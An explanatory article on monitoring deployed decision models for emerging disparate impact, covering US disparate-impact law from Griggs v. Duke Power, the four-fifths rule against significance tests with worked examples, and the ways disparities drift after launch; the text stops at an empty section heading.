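# Monitoring deployed AI models for emerging disparate impact

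## What disparate impact is and what happens to a model after launch

Disparate impact is a doctrine of US civil rights law under which a practice that applies the same rule to everybody can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, such as a race or a sex, without sufficient justification. Many such practices are now statistical models that help select people for jobs, loans or medical care. Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that organisations typically audit these models once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards.

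Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants get an interview. At launch, an auditor finds that the model selects 50% of applicants in group A and 47% in group B, and approves it. A year later, the model still selects 50% of group A but only 38% of group B. The model hasn't changed, but the employer has moved its advertising to new job boards, which bring in more group B applicants who lack the experience the job requires. Real hiring models can screen millions of applications. Bommasani et al. (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from a single vendor, pymetrics.

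### The rates, on one table of applicants

The counts behind the example look like this.

| | Applicants | Would do the job well | Selected, of those who would | Selected, of those who would not | Selected in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, on both dates | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group B, at launch | 400 | 180 | 144 | 44 | 188 |
| Group B, a year later | 400 | 120 | 96 | 56 | 152 |

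A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision, here an interview. For group B at launch it is 188 out of 400, or 47%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so group B's ratio was 0.94 at launch and is 0.76 a year later. (US employment practice has a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The screen has crossed that line.)

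The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts, which here is doing the job well. It is 50% in group A, and in group B it fell from 45% to 30%. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model marks as having it, here 80% of the applicants who would do well. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model marks as having it, here 20% of the applicants who would not do well. Both rates are the same in both groups and on both dates. Real employers don't have a table this complete, because they don't learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

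How can the selection rate fall when the model's treatment of good and bad candidates stays the same? The three quantities fit together in one line:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group B a year later, that gives a selection rate of 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38. Each percentage point drop in the base rate lowers the selection rate by 0.6 points, the difference between the true and false positive rates. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result that if an outcome becomes more or less common within a group, but the distribution of model inputs among people in that group with each outcome stays the same, the group's true and false positive rates stay the same and its selection rate changes. This condition is strong, and the example meets it only by construction.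 Asiaee and Aryan consider it most plausible when the underlying risk has changed but the link between people's characteristics and their outcomes has not.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The model is right about 80% of the applicants in each group on each date, so a manager watching accuracy would see no change all year. Narla describes the same pattern in lending, where accuracy on the business dashboard holds steady while the gap between groups widens past the limit that would have blocked the launch. No alert fires because nobody is measuring the gap.

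Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance turn out to have the outcome. Suppose the hiring model gives everyone it selects a 79% chance of success, the overall rate at launch (544 good performers among 688 people selected). That is close to the actual rate for both groups at launch, 80% in A and 77% in B. A year later it is still right for group A, but only 96 of the 152 people selected from group B, or 63%, do the job well. The same score now corresponds to different success rates in the two groups, even though their true and false positive rates are still equal.

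All of these changes come from a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Shifts can be abrupt. In the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, patients and their symptoms changed so much that one model for spotting sepsis raised 43% more alerts and its operators temporarily disabled it (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*).

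### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three steps

None of these numbers is enough to determine whether the employer has broken the law. US courts decide that using a line of reasoning that began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before it took effect, Duke Power kept Black employees at a North Carolina plant in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for work outside that department, and in July 1965, on the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 18% of Black men had a high school diploma, and 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed the tests. If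 these figures are treated as selection rates, dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives impact ratios of about 0.53 for the diploma and 0.10 for the tests.

According to *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group, other employers across the South that had discriminated openly took up aptitude tests after the Act passed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for Title VII, responded with guidance in 1966 and 1970 that a test had to measure something relevant to the job.

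The court of appeals in *Griggs* found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding but still ruled against the company, without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at the "consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The company had never studied whether diplomas or test scores were associated with good work. A vice-president testified only that the company believed the requirements would improve the workforce generally. Employees who met neither requirement continued to do their jobs satisfactorily.

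Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Even the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in an opinion on those provisions issued during the current dispute over the doctrine, describes Congress as having acquiesced in *Griggs*. Section 703(k) of the EEOC's text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* sets out the three steps a case now follows.

1. The person complaining must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Pointing at an unbalanced workforce is not enough. If the parts of a decision process cannot be pulled apart for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.
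2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". For a test or a model, the usual evidence is a validation study, which checks whether scores predict performance in the job.
3. Even an employer that succeeds can still lose, if the person complaining shows that an alternative practice would meet the need with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it.

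The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates the sequence with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule excludes far more women than men. The employer replies that staff have to reach the top shelves. The applicants answer that shorter staff could use a step stool.

The burden of proof was long disputed. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court eased the employer's burden at the second step, requiring it only to produce some evidence of a justification. Congress reversed this in 1991 and put the burden of persuasion on the employer. But Congress kept the Court's requirement that plaintiffs identify the specific practice at fault, so someone who suspects a hiring model generally has to separate the model's effect from that of the interviews and background checks around it.

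The law is less clear about how strong the employer's justification must be. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, observes in *Major Issues in the Federal Law of Employment Discrimination* that Burger's opinion in *Griggs* used two standards in consecutive sentences, "business necessity" and a relation to job performance, and that Congress adopted both phrases in 1991. The Center traces this ambiguity to an older one about the doctrine's purpose. A modest justification should be enough if the doctrine exists to catch employers who hide discriminatory intent behind neutral rules, but the justification has to be strong if the doctrine exists to discourage any practice that disproportionately excludes a group. A company defending a model with a weak but real link to job performance could therefore win under the first reading and lose under the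 second.

Courts and agencies have also applied the doctrine beyond employment, to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and to housing under the Fair Housing Act. The procedures vary by statute.

### Disparity, adverse impact, disparate impact and intent

Many writers use "adverse impact" and "disparate impact" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what an alert from a monitoring system means. A disparity is any measured difference between groups in a system's decisions or errors, whether or not it is justified or lawful. The hiring screen's disparity was three percentage points at launch and is twelve now. Adverse impact is a disparity in selection rates large enough to meet the test that US employers and agencies apply. By the usual rule of thumb, the screen did not show adverse impact at launch but did a year later. Disparate impact is a ground of legal liability that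 also depends on the employer's justification and the available alternatives. Software can compute a disparity from a log of decisions and compare it with a threshold, but it cannot establish that a practice is unlawful, because the log doesn't record whether the score predicts good work or whether a fairer screen was available.

Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, is a separate claim that requires the plaintiff to prove a motive. Under section 703(k)(2), business necessity is not a defence to it. Under Title VII, a finding of disparate treatment can also bring damages that are not available for disparate impact. Constitutional equal protection claims require proof of intent too, so a gap in selection rates cannot sustain one by itself.

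Both claims become relevant when an employer tries to close a gap. Lowering the cutoff score for group B would bring the impact ratio back up within a day, but section 703(l) prohibits using different cutoff scores, or adjusting scores, on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### The level of a disparity and its change

Someone monitoring a model can ask whether there is a disparity now and whether the disparity has changed since launch. These questions are easy to confuse in the hiring example because the answer to both is yes. But the two answers differ often enough that whoever writes a monitoring plan has to specify which question it is for.

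If Duke Power's pass rates had stayed at 58% and 6% every year, a check for change would never have triggered an alert, even though the impact ratio was 0.10. Stable rates would not have helped the company in court either, because none of the three steps involves a launch date or a trend.

A gap can also move but stay small. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) studied a credit model under partly simulated economic conditions. The racial gap in the model's selection rates ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 across the test years and moved most during a simulated recession. Fairness researchers commonly accept a gap of up to 0.1, though this convention has no legal force. A monitor using that threshold would have raised no alert, but a sufficiently sensitive check for change would have.

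A disparity can also shrink without intervention and still be large. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where assessors set each home's taxable value and keep it until the next reassessment. In the southern suburbs in 2017, cheaper homes had much higher assessments relative to their sale prices. If one home sold for twice as much as another, its ratio of assessed value to price was roughly 27% lower. Prices in the cheaper neighbourhoods then rose faster, and the figure fell to about 23%, still a serious disparity, before anyone had changed an assessed value.

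Disparity drift, which some authors call fairness drift, is a change over time in a disparity that a deployed system produces. The most detailed evidence on real patients comes from Davis and colleagues, who trained three models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tracked the models every quarter through 2023. The full cohort included about 1.7 million operations. The readmission model got worse overall, but its gaps between Black and white patients stayed stable. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both groups, and faster for Black patients. All three models were more accurate for women from the start, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, and this gap grew over time.

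A gap between groups can narrow because a model gets worse for the better-served group, so a narrowing gap is not necessarily good news. Davis and colleagues found this in the pneumonia model, where the difference in calibration between men and women shrank over the decade because the predictions deteriorated for men and held steady for women. Meanwhile, the accuracy gap between men and women widened. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and women made up only about 9% of the operations, but a gap can narrow this way in any model.

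The distinction also determines what to do after an alert. Narla built a monitor that starts at deployment and adds up how far a model's selection gap exceeds 0.1. On simulated shifts, it could tell models that had never met this limit from models that met it and later slipped, though Narla did not observe drift in a live system. If a model never met the limit, the decision to launch it needs revisiting, because there is no later event to look for. When a model met the limit and then slipped, something changed after launch, and an investigator can find out what.

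## The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The hiring screen's impact ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.76 in a year, below the usual threshold of 0.8. The ratio measures the size of the gap but not whether it is due to chance, and even two groups with identical prospects will have somewhat different selection rates in any finite batch of applicants. US enforcement agencies have mostly judged the size of a gap with the four-fifths rule. Courts have relied on significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The two approaches give the same result for the hiring screen on both dates, but they give conflicting results on plenty of other data, and people have argued since the 1970s about which to believe.

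### How the threshold came to be 80%

The four-fifths rule began as a way to spare officials from doing statistics. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official justification for the number, only an anecdotal account of the drafters' meeting. According to that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff couldn't run one. Some favoured a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. If a ratio passed that threshold, no significance test was needed.

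Federal contract-compliance officials adopted the four-fifths rule in a 1974 memo as a trigger for closer scrutiny. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice had been working from two rival sets of guidelines, and in 1978 they wrote the rule into the joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. At the time, the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, note that the EEOC adopted the rule without any formal analysis or simulation of how it would behave.

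Some employers and professionals criticized the draft because they wanted a significance test as the basic measure, while some civil rights groups objected that the rule permitted some unlawful discrimination. The agencies rejected both positions in the notice that introduced the Guidelines, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They replied that most employers don't hire enough people for most jobs to make statistical significance the main criterion, and that courts had found adverse impact without it in *Griggs* and other cases.

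### The rule and its exceptions

The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* gives an example of the calculation, with hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians, since the Hispanic ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

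Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must validate it, justify it in some other way or change it. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact need not produce any evidence that it works. Validation is technical and expensive, so employers have had good reason to stay above 0.8, as Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

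Section 4D of the rules, which sets out the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), also allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has brought in an unusual pool of minority or female applicants. (An employer whose ratio fell because new job boards attracted less experienced applicants, as in the hiring example, might try to invoke the recruiting exception.) When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in use elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and employs few members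 of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The EEOC uses arrest records to illustrate how a difference small enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact. If a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide, the pass rates are 90% and 96%, and the impact ratio is about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. Neither the Guidelines nor the EEOC's answers give a numerical threshold for practical significance, and most of the later dispute stems from that omission.

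The Labor Department's copy of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* was still in the federal code in June 2026, though the government plans to withdraw them. Courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as binding. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that it was no more than a rule of thumb for courts, and Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

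Watkins and Chen show how researchers in algorithmic fairness turned the four-fifths rule into a formula, named it "disparate impact" and built it into widely used software toolkits without the rule's exceptions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still describes the rule as the dominant legal test.

### The z-test and Fisher's exact test

Write n for the number of applicants in a group, x for the number selected and p for the selection rate, x/n. If group A has the higher rate, then

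impact ratio = p_B / p_A

The pooled two-proportion z-test starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying rate, and estimates that rate by lumping everybody together:

p = (x_A + x_B) / (n_A + n_B)

It then divides the observed gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance would produce under that assumption:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

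For the hiring screen at launch, p is 688/1,400, or 0.491, the standard error is 0.0296, and z is 0.03/0.0296, or about 1.0. Groups with identical underlying rates would show a gap at least that wide, in one direction or the other, about three times in ten. A year later z is 4.1, and chance would produce such a gap about once in 20,000 times. This probability is the p-value. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which means a z beyond 1.96 in either direction. (The chi-squared test, which courts also use, gives the same verdict for two groups, since its statistic is simply z squared.)

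The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the underlying rates are equal. It is easy to misread as the probability that the rates are equal, or even that the employer is innocent.

The z-test relies on an approximation that breaks down when few people are selected or few are rejected. Fisher's exact test avoids it by counting. It holds fixed the size of each group and the total number selected, K, and asks how the selections could have fallen if they had nothing to do with group. With N applicants in all, the probability that exactly k of the K selections go to group B is

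C(n_B, k) × C(n_A, K − k) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding up the probabilities of the observed result and of every result at least as unlikely gives the p-value.

Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths. But there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to pick five people out of twenty, and women get two jobs or fewer in 7,752 of them, so random selection would produce a result at least this bad for women half the time. If a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women instead, the ratio is the same but the evidence is much stronger. Still, z is only 1.6 and Fisher's p-value is about 0.14, which would not satisfy a court that insisted on the 5% level.

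### "Two or three standard deviations"

Courts often express significance in standard deviations rather than p-values. The practice comes from a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand jury selection. Hidalgo County, Texas, was 79.1% Mexican-American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people as grand jurors, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. Random selection would have produced about 688 on average. The standard deviation of that count is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court put the odds of that happening by chance at less than 1 in 10^140. It wrote that in samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations".

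The Court did not say whether the threshold is two standard deviations or three. The choice matters because chance produces a deviation of more than two standard deviations about once in 22 tries, and of more than three about once in 370.

Three months later the Court applied the method to hiring, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government had accused a school district outside St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. Whether that was a significant shortfall depended on which area's teachers were used for comparison. Across St. Louis city and county, 15.4% of teachers were Black, which implies about 62 Black hires and a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. But the city had a policy of trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black. Without the city the figure was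 5.7%, which implies 23 Black hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which area to use, and warned in a footnote that it wasn't requiring precise calculations of significance.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the government had already proved its case. One of his law clerks calculated that even on the 5.7% figure, random hiring had only about a 5% chance of producing so large a disparity. The clerk's figure is compatible with the Court's "less than two" because the usual two-sided test also counts surpluses of the same size, which roughly doubles the probability. The same result can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, so anyone setting up a monitor should choose between them in advance.

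Both cases compared the people chosen with an outside population. In *Castaneda* there were no applicants, because jury commissioners picked names from the community. In *Hazelwood* people had applied, but the trial record had no clear figures on their race. The operator of a deployed model can usually tell from the decision log who applied, and can compare the groups of applicants directly. The Court wrote that applicant data, if reliable, would be "very relevant".

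### Three cases in which the measures disagree

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | z | Lower group's rejection rate ÷ higher group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 39% | 100 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% and 47% | 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 98% and 92% | 500 | 0.94 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

With 100 applicants per group and selection rates of 50% and 39%, the four-fifths rule indicates adverse impact, but a gap this wide would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The employer can fairly say that the difference isn't significant, but not that there is no difference. If the true rates were 50% and 39%, a z-test on samples of this size would detect the gap only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 320 applicants per group.

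With 10,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 50% and 47%, the results are reversed. The gap passes the four-fifths rule, since the ratio of the rates is 0.94, but it is statistically significant. Chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in 100,000 tries, so it is almost certainly real. The gap is only three percentage points, but if both groups had been selected at the combined rate of 48.5%, 150 more people from the lower group would have been selected.

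Pass rates of 98% and 92% have the same impact ratio, 0.94, as pass rates of 50% and 47%. But in the first pair, people in the lower group fail four times as often, 8% against 2%. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails far more often than the other, which is why the agencies made an exception for arrest records. A model that flags a small share of customers for fraud, or of employees for dismissal, could therefore flag members of one group at many times the rate of another and still have an impact ratio well above 0.8.

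### False alarms from small samples

Suppose two groups have exactly the same true selection rate, 50%. How often will an auditor see adverse impact anyway?

| Applicants per group | Impact ratio below 0.8 | Significant at the 5% level (z-test) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 5% | 0.05% |

With 50 applicants per group, the lower rate falls below four-fifths of the higher about a quarter of the time. With 500 per group, that happens about once in 2,000. The significance test has a false alarm rate close to 5% at every size, because its threshold widens and narrows with the sample. (Fisher's test is more cautious in small samples. With 50 per group its false alarm rate is about 3.5%.)

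A selective employer can have a small-sample problem even with a thousand applicants, because the reliability of the ratio depends mostly on how many people are selected. If the true selection rate in both groups is 10% rather than 50%, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 24% of the time even with 500 applicants per group, much as it did with 50 applicants at the higher rate.

Simulations of more realistic hiring give similar results. Roth, Bobko and Switzer simulated employers that use one test to screen applicants and another to choose among those who pass, with pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants. In some simulations, the two groups had identical score distributions, the minority made up 12% of a pool of 200 (24 people), and the employer selected 10% or 30% on the predictor. The four-fifths rule gave a false alarm in 10% to 35% of these cases. Adding a significance test eliminated many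 of the false alarms, with the clearest benefit in moderately sized samples.

Another run of the simulation used the score differences that earlier research had found between ethnic groups on real tests. In that run, an employer that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Unlike the false alarms, these violations reflect real differences in the groups' scores. A validity study is needed to determine whether those differences reflect ability to do the job or a defect in the test, because the ratio can't distinguish between the two.

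*Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* sets out a model for computing exactly how often the rule will find adverse impact that doesn't exist, or miss adverse impact that does, when the number of people to be selected is fixed in advance. Because significance tests become so sensitive in very large samples, Ercan (2012), in *Assessing Adverse Impact*, compared the four-fifths rule and two significance tests with a new statistic intended as an alternative measure of practical significance.

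Some audits of AI systems also use small samples. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested whether language models acting as agents treat people differently by the race and sex their names suggest. Of 34 comparisons, one fell below four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.774 in a hiring task. The model selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. A separate randomization test supported the difference, but the study used only 24 synthetic profiles. The paper treats the ratio as a screening statistic rather than a finding about any deployed system.

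### Moving one or two hires

The agencies knew about the problem of small numbers and supplied a check that needs no statistical test. In the EEOC's example, an employer hired 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If one more Black applicant had been hired in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies generally won't demand validation or take action when moving a single job changes which group has the higher rate. A related check compares the number hired with the number expected at the employer's overall rate. Here that rate is 19%, so 3.8 Black hires would be expected, and the shortfall is less than one person.

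This check gives less protection against false alarms than it seems to. In the simulation above with 50 applicants per group and equal true rates of 50%, a ratio below 0.8 nearly always means a gap of at least four or five hires. Moving one hire from one group to the other narrows the gap by only two, so the check would dismiss practically none of those false alarms. It is useful when an employer hires a handful of people, but it makes almost no difference in the middle range, where the rule gives a false alarm a quarter of the time. If the lower rate continues over time, the EEOC will still treat it as adverse impact.

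Some federal courts have also asked whether a statistically significant result would survive if a few more people from the lower group had passed. With 100 applicants per group, pass rates of 50% and 35% give a z of 2.1, which is significant. If two more people from the lower group had passed, z would be 1.9, which isn't. A plaintiff might reply that a small change can push any result near a threshold across it, and that testing changes in only one direction favours the employer. The check is more informative as a warning that the evidence is thin than as a reason to discard it.

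### Practical against statistical significance

The clearest court dispute over the two kinds of significance is *Jones v. City of Boston*, which concerned the Boston Police Department's testing of officers' hair for cocaine and other drugs. Seven Black officers whom the department fired, along with a cadet, an applicant and an officer who kept his job, sued over the programme (Kayatta 2014). More than 99% of the white people tested and more than 98% of the Black people tested passed, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. The Black pass rate was at least 97% of the white rate, so the trial judge, applying the four-fifths rule, held that the question was "not even close" (Califano and Kappelman 2012).

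The court of appeals reversed him in 2014. It accepted that the difference was statistically significant and refused to require practical significance as well. According to Courthouse News, the judges gave the example of a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers, which could dismiss 90 Black officers and no white ones without breaching the four-fifths rule, because 82% of the Black officers would remain. (The z for that gap is about 15.) The judges also saw no workable replacement for the ratio, since no statute, regulation or precedent offered another mathematical measure of practical significance. Maatman and Riley (2014) report that the judges saw little need for one, because plaintiffs generally need large samples to show that a small impact is statistically significant, so that requirement would by itself keep many trivial cases out of court.

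That last argument is reasonable for a police department but fails for a model that a vendor runs for hundreds of employers. With a million applicants per group and selection rates near 50%, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is statistically significant, even though the impact ratio is 0.997. Almost no real process selects two groups at rates that close, so at this scale the result of a significance test mostly reflects how much data the vendor has.

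The four-fifths rule applies the same ratio to employers of every size, is easy to compute, and doesn't flag a disparity merely because the sample grew. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, relied on the ratio because, with thousands of applicants, even minor differences were statistically significant. The ratio can also detect large gaps at small employers, which a significance test would usually miss. The EEOC gave this as its reason for preferring the rule.

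The four-fifths rule is less uniform than it looks. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios of Black to white hiring rates are 0.75 and 0.81, so the rule indicates adverse impact only at the first employer, even though its gap is half a percentage point and the second's is 17 points. A small employer with no real disparity can also fail the test repeatedly by chance. The 0.8 threshold was a compromise between two committee factions and was not based on how much harm a gap does.

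The argument for significance tests is that a plaintiff has to show that a practice causes the disparity, and chance is the first rival explanation to rule out. A significance test does that with a known error rate, and it picks up real differences that the four-fifths ratio hides when nearly everyone passes. A finding at this first step does not by itself make the employer liable. After its ruling on the Boston test, the First Circuit sent the case back for the lower court to consider the justification and the alternatives. Employers may answer that a defence is expensive, and that requiring one for every detectable difference will mean requiring one from every large employer.

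Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance is the obvious compromise, and it works well for mid-sized gaps. It removes the false alarms of small samples and the trivial findings of large ones, but it misses any disparity that either criterion misses. A small employer with a severe disparity is not flagged because it has too little data to reach significance. The Boston police are not flagged either, because almost everyone passes the department's test and the ratio stays above 0.8.

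Reporting both measures and weighing them together has better support than requiring both. Raghavan and Kim find that courts in practice consider the size of an effect alongside its significance without a fixed formula, and recommend the same for algorithms. *Representative Cross Section* (2026), a law review note on jury selection, likewise argues for using two measures of size together with the standard deviation test, because the simple difference in percentages fails to protect small minorities. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) guidance took a similar view, warning, according to Raghavan and Kim, that the four-fifths rule was no substitute for a significance test. Relying on judgment makes decisions less predictable, which is a drawback for vendors that want a clear threshold for approving a model.

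A confidence interval for the impact ratio shows size and uncertainty together. To a good approximation, the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of

√[ (1 − p_A)/x_A + (1 − p_B)/x_B ]

and taking 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval. For rates of 50% and 39% with 100 applicants per group, the interval runs from 0.57 to 1.07, so the data are compatible with a severe disparity and with none. For 50% and 47% with 10,000 per group it runs from 0.91 to 0.97, a gap that is certainly there and certainly smaller than the four-fifths rule would catch. The hiring screen a year after launch has a ratio of 0.76 and an interval from 0.66 to 0.87. Group B is clearly behind. Whether its true ratio is below 0.8 is still open, even with 1,400 applicants.

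## How disparities emerge and change after launch

The hiring screen's impact ratio fell because new job boards changed who applied. An employer that saw the same fall in its own logs would also have to consider a new cutoff, a vendor's update, recruiters who had stopped following the score, and the effects of the model's own earlier decisions. Several of these causes can occur together and offset each other, so the ratio can stay steady even when something has changed.

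### Who applies, and how often the outcome occurs

If a group merely becomes a larger share of the applicants, its own rates stay the same. Women's share of operations at US veterans' hospitals rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, according to Davis and colleagues, and that alone would not change how often a model is wrong about women. It would change how many women the errors affect. Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, describe an extreme version, in which a group that was rare in the training data becomes the majority and a weakness that few people had noticed becomes the model's main problem. (Their experiments compare US states in a single year, so they don't show this happening over time.)

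The gap between groups changes when the mix of people within a group changes. Suppose a model selects every applicant with a certificate and nobody without one, and 60% of certificate holders and 20% of other applicants would do the job well. If half of group B's applicants hold the certificate, the model selects 75% of the group's good performers. If only a quarter hold it, the model selects 50% of them, even though the 60% and 20% rates have not changed.

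Sometimes the operator changes the population on which a model is used. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader population, and the number rose to 136, although it was only 22 among the original kind of patient. The paper doesn't break these figures down by race or sex, but if the new clinics had served mostly one group, flags would have become much less likely to be correct for that group than for others.

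Base rates can change even if the same kinds of people keep applying. At the veterans' hospitals, unplanned readmissions within 30 days of surgery fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. They were more common among Black patients than white patients, particularly between 2016 and 2020. As the hiring example showed, a group's selection rate moves with its base rate even when its true and false positive rates stay fixed. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this makes equal selection rates fragile. Suppose a model that does better than guessing selects two groups at the same rate, and their base rates then change. The selection rates stay equal only if

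change in A's base rate × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = change in B's base rate × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If those rates are 80% and 20% in both groups, the two base rates have to move by exactly the same number of percentage points. A recession that lowered the share of people who repay by 10 points in one group and 5 in the other would lower approvals by 6 points and 3 points, and a lender that started with equal approval rates would have a 3-point gap. Economic shocks rarely hit two groups equally, so a lender that equalises approval rates at launch should expect them to separate.

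### When the same facts predict something different

Concept drift is a change in the link between people's characteristics and the outcome, and it can happen even when the applicants and base rates stay the same. For example, a gap between jobs might predict poor performance in ordinary times but predict little after a wave of layoffs. If the layoffs fell mainly on one group, a model that still penalises the gap will underrate that group.

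Cook County's property assessments are a real example. Resales of the same homes show that prices in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, while prices in the most expensive fifth never rose by more than 10% in a year. In 2023 the assessor's office revalued the area with a new machine learning model, and the new values roughly matched the price level each neighbourhood had reached. But prices rose by only 4% in the cheapest fifth that year, compared with 6% in the most expensive, and the new values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest.

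In 2017, a southern neighbourhood where homes sold for twice as much as in another had an average ratio of assessed value to price about 15% lower. By 2022, that difference had disappeared and slightly reversed, mostly because prices had grown unevenly. The 2023 revaluation then brought back a difference of about 5%. In Chicago, where prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods kept rising faster than elsewhere, the same algorithm made the opposite error and set values too low where prices had risen fastest. Liu presents the broken trend as a likely but unproven explanation, and the contrast between the two areas supports it.

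### Thresholds and rules added on top of the model

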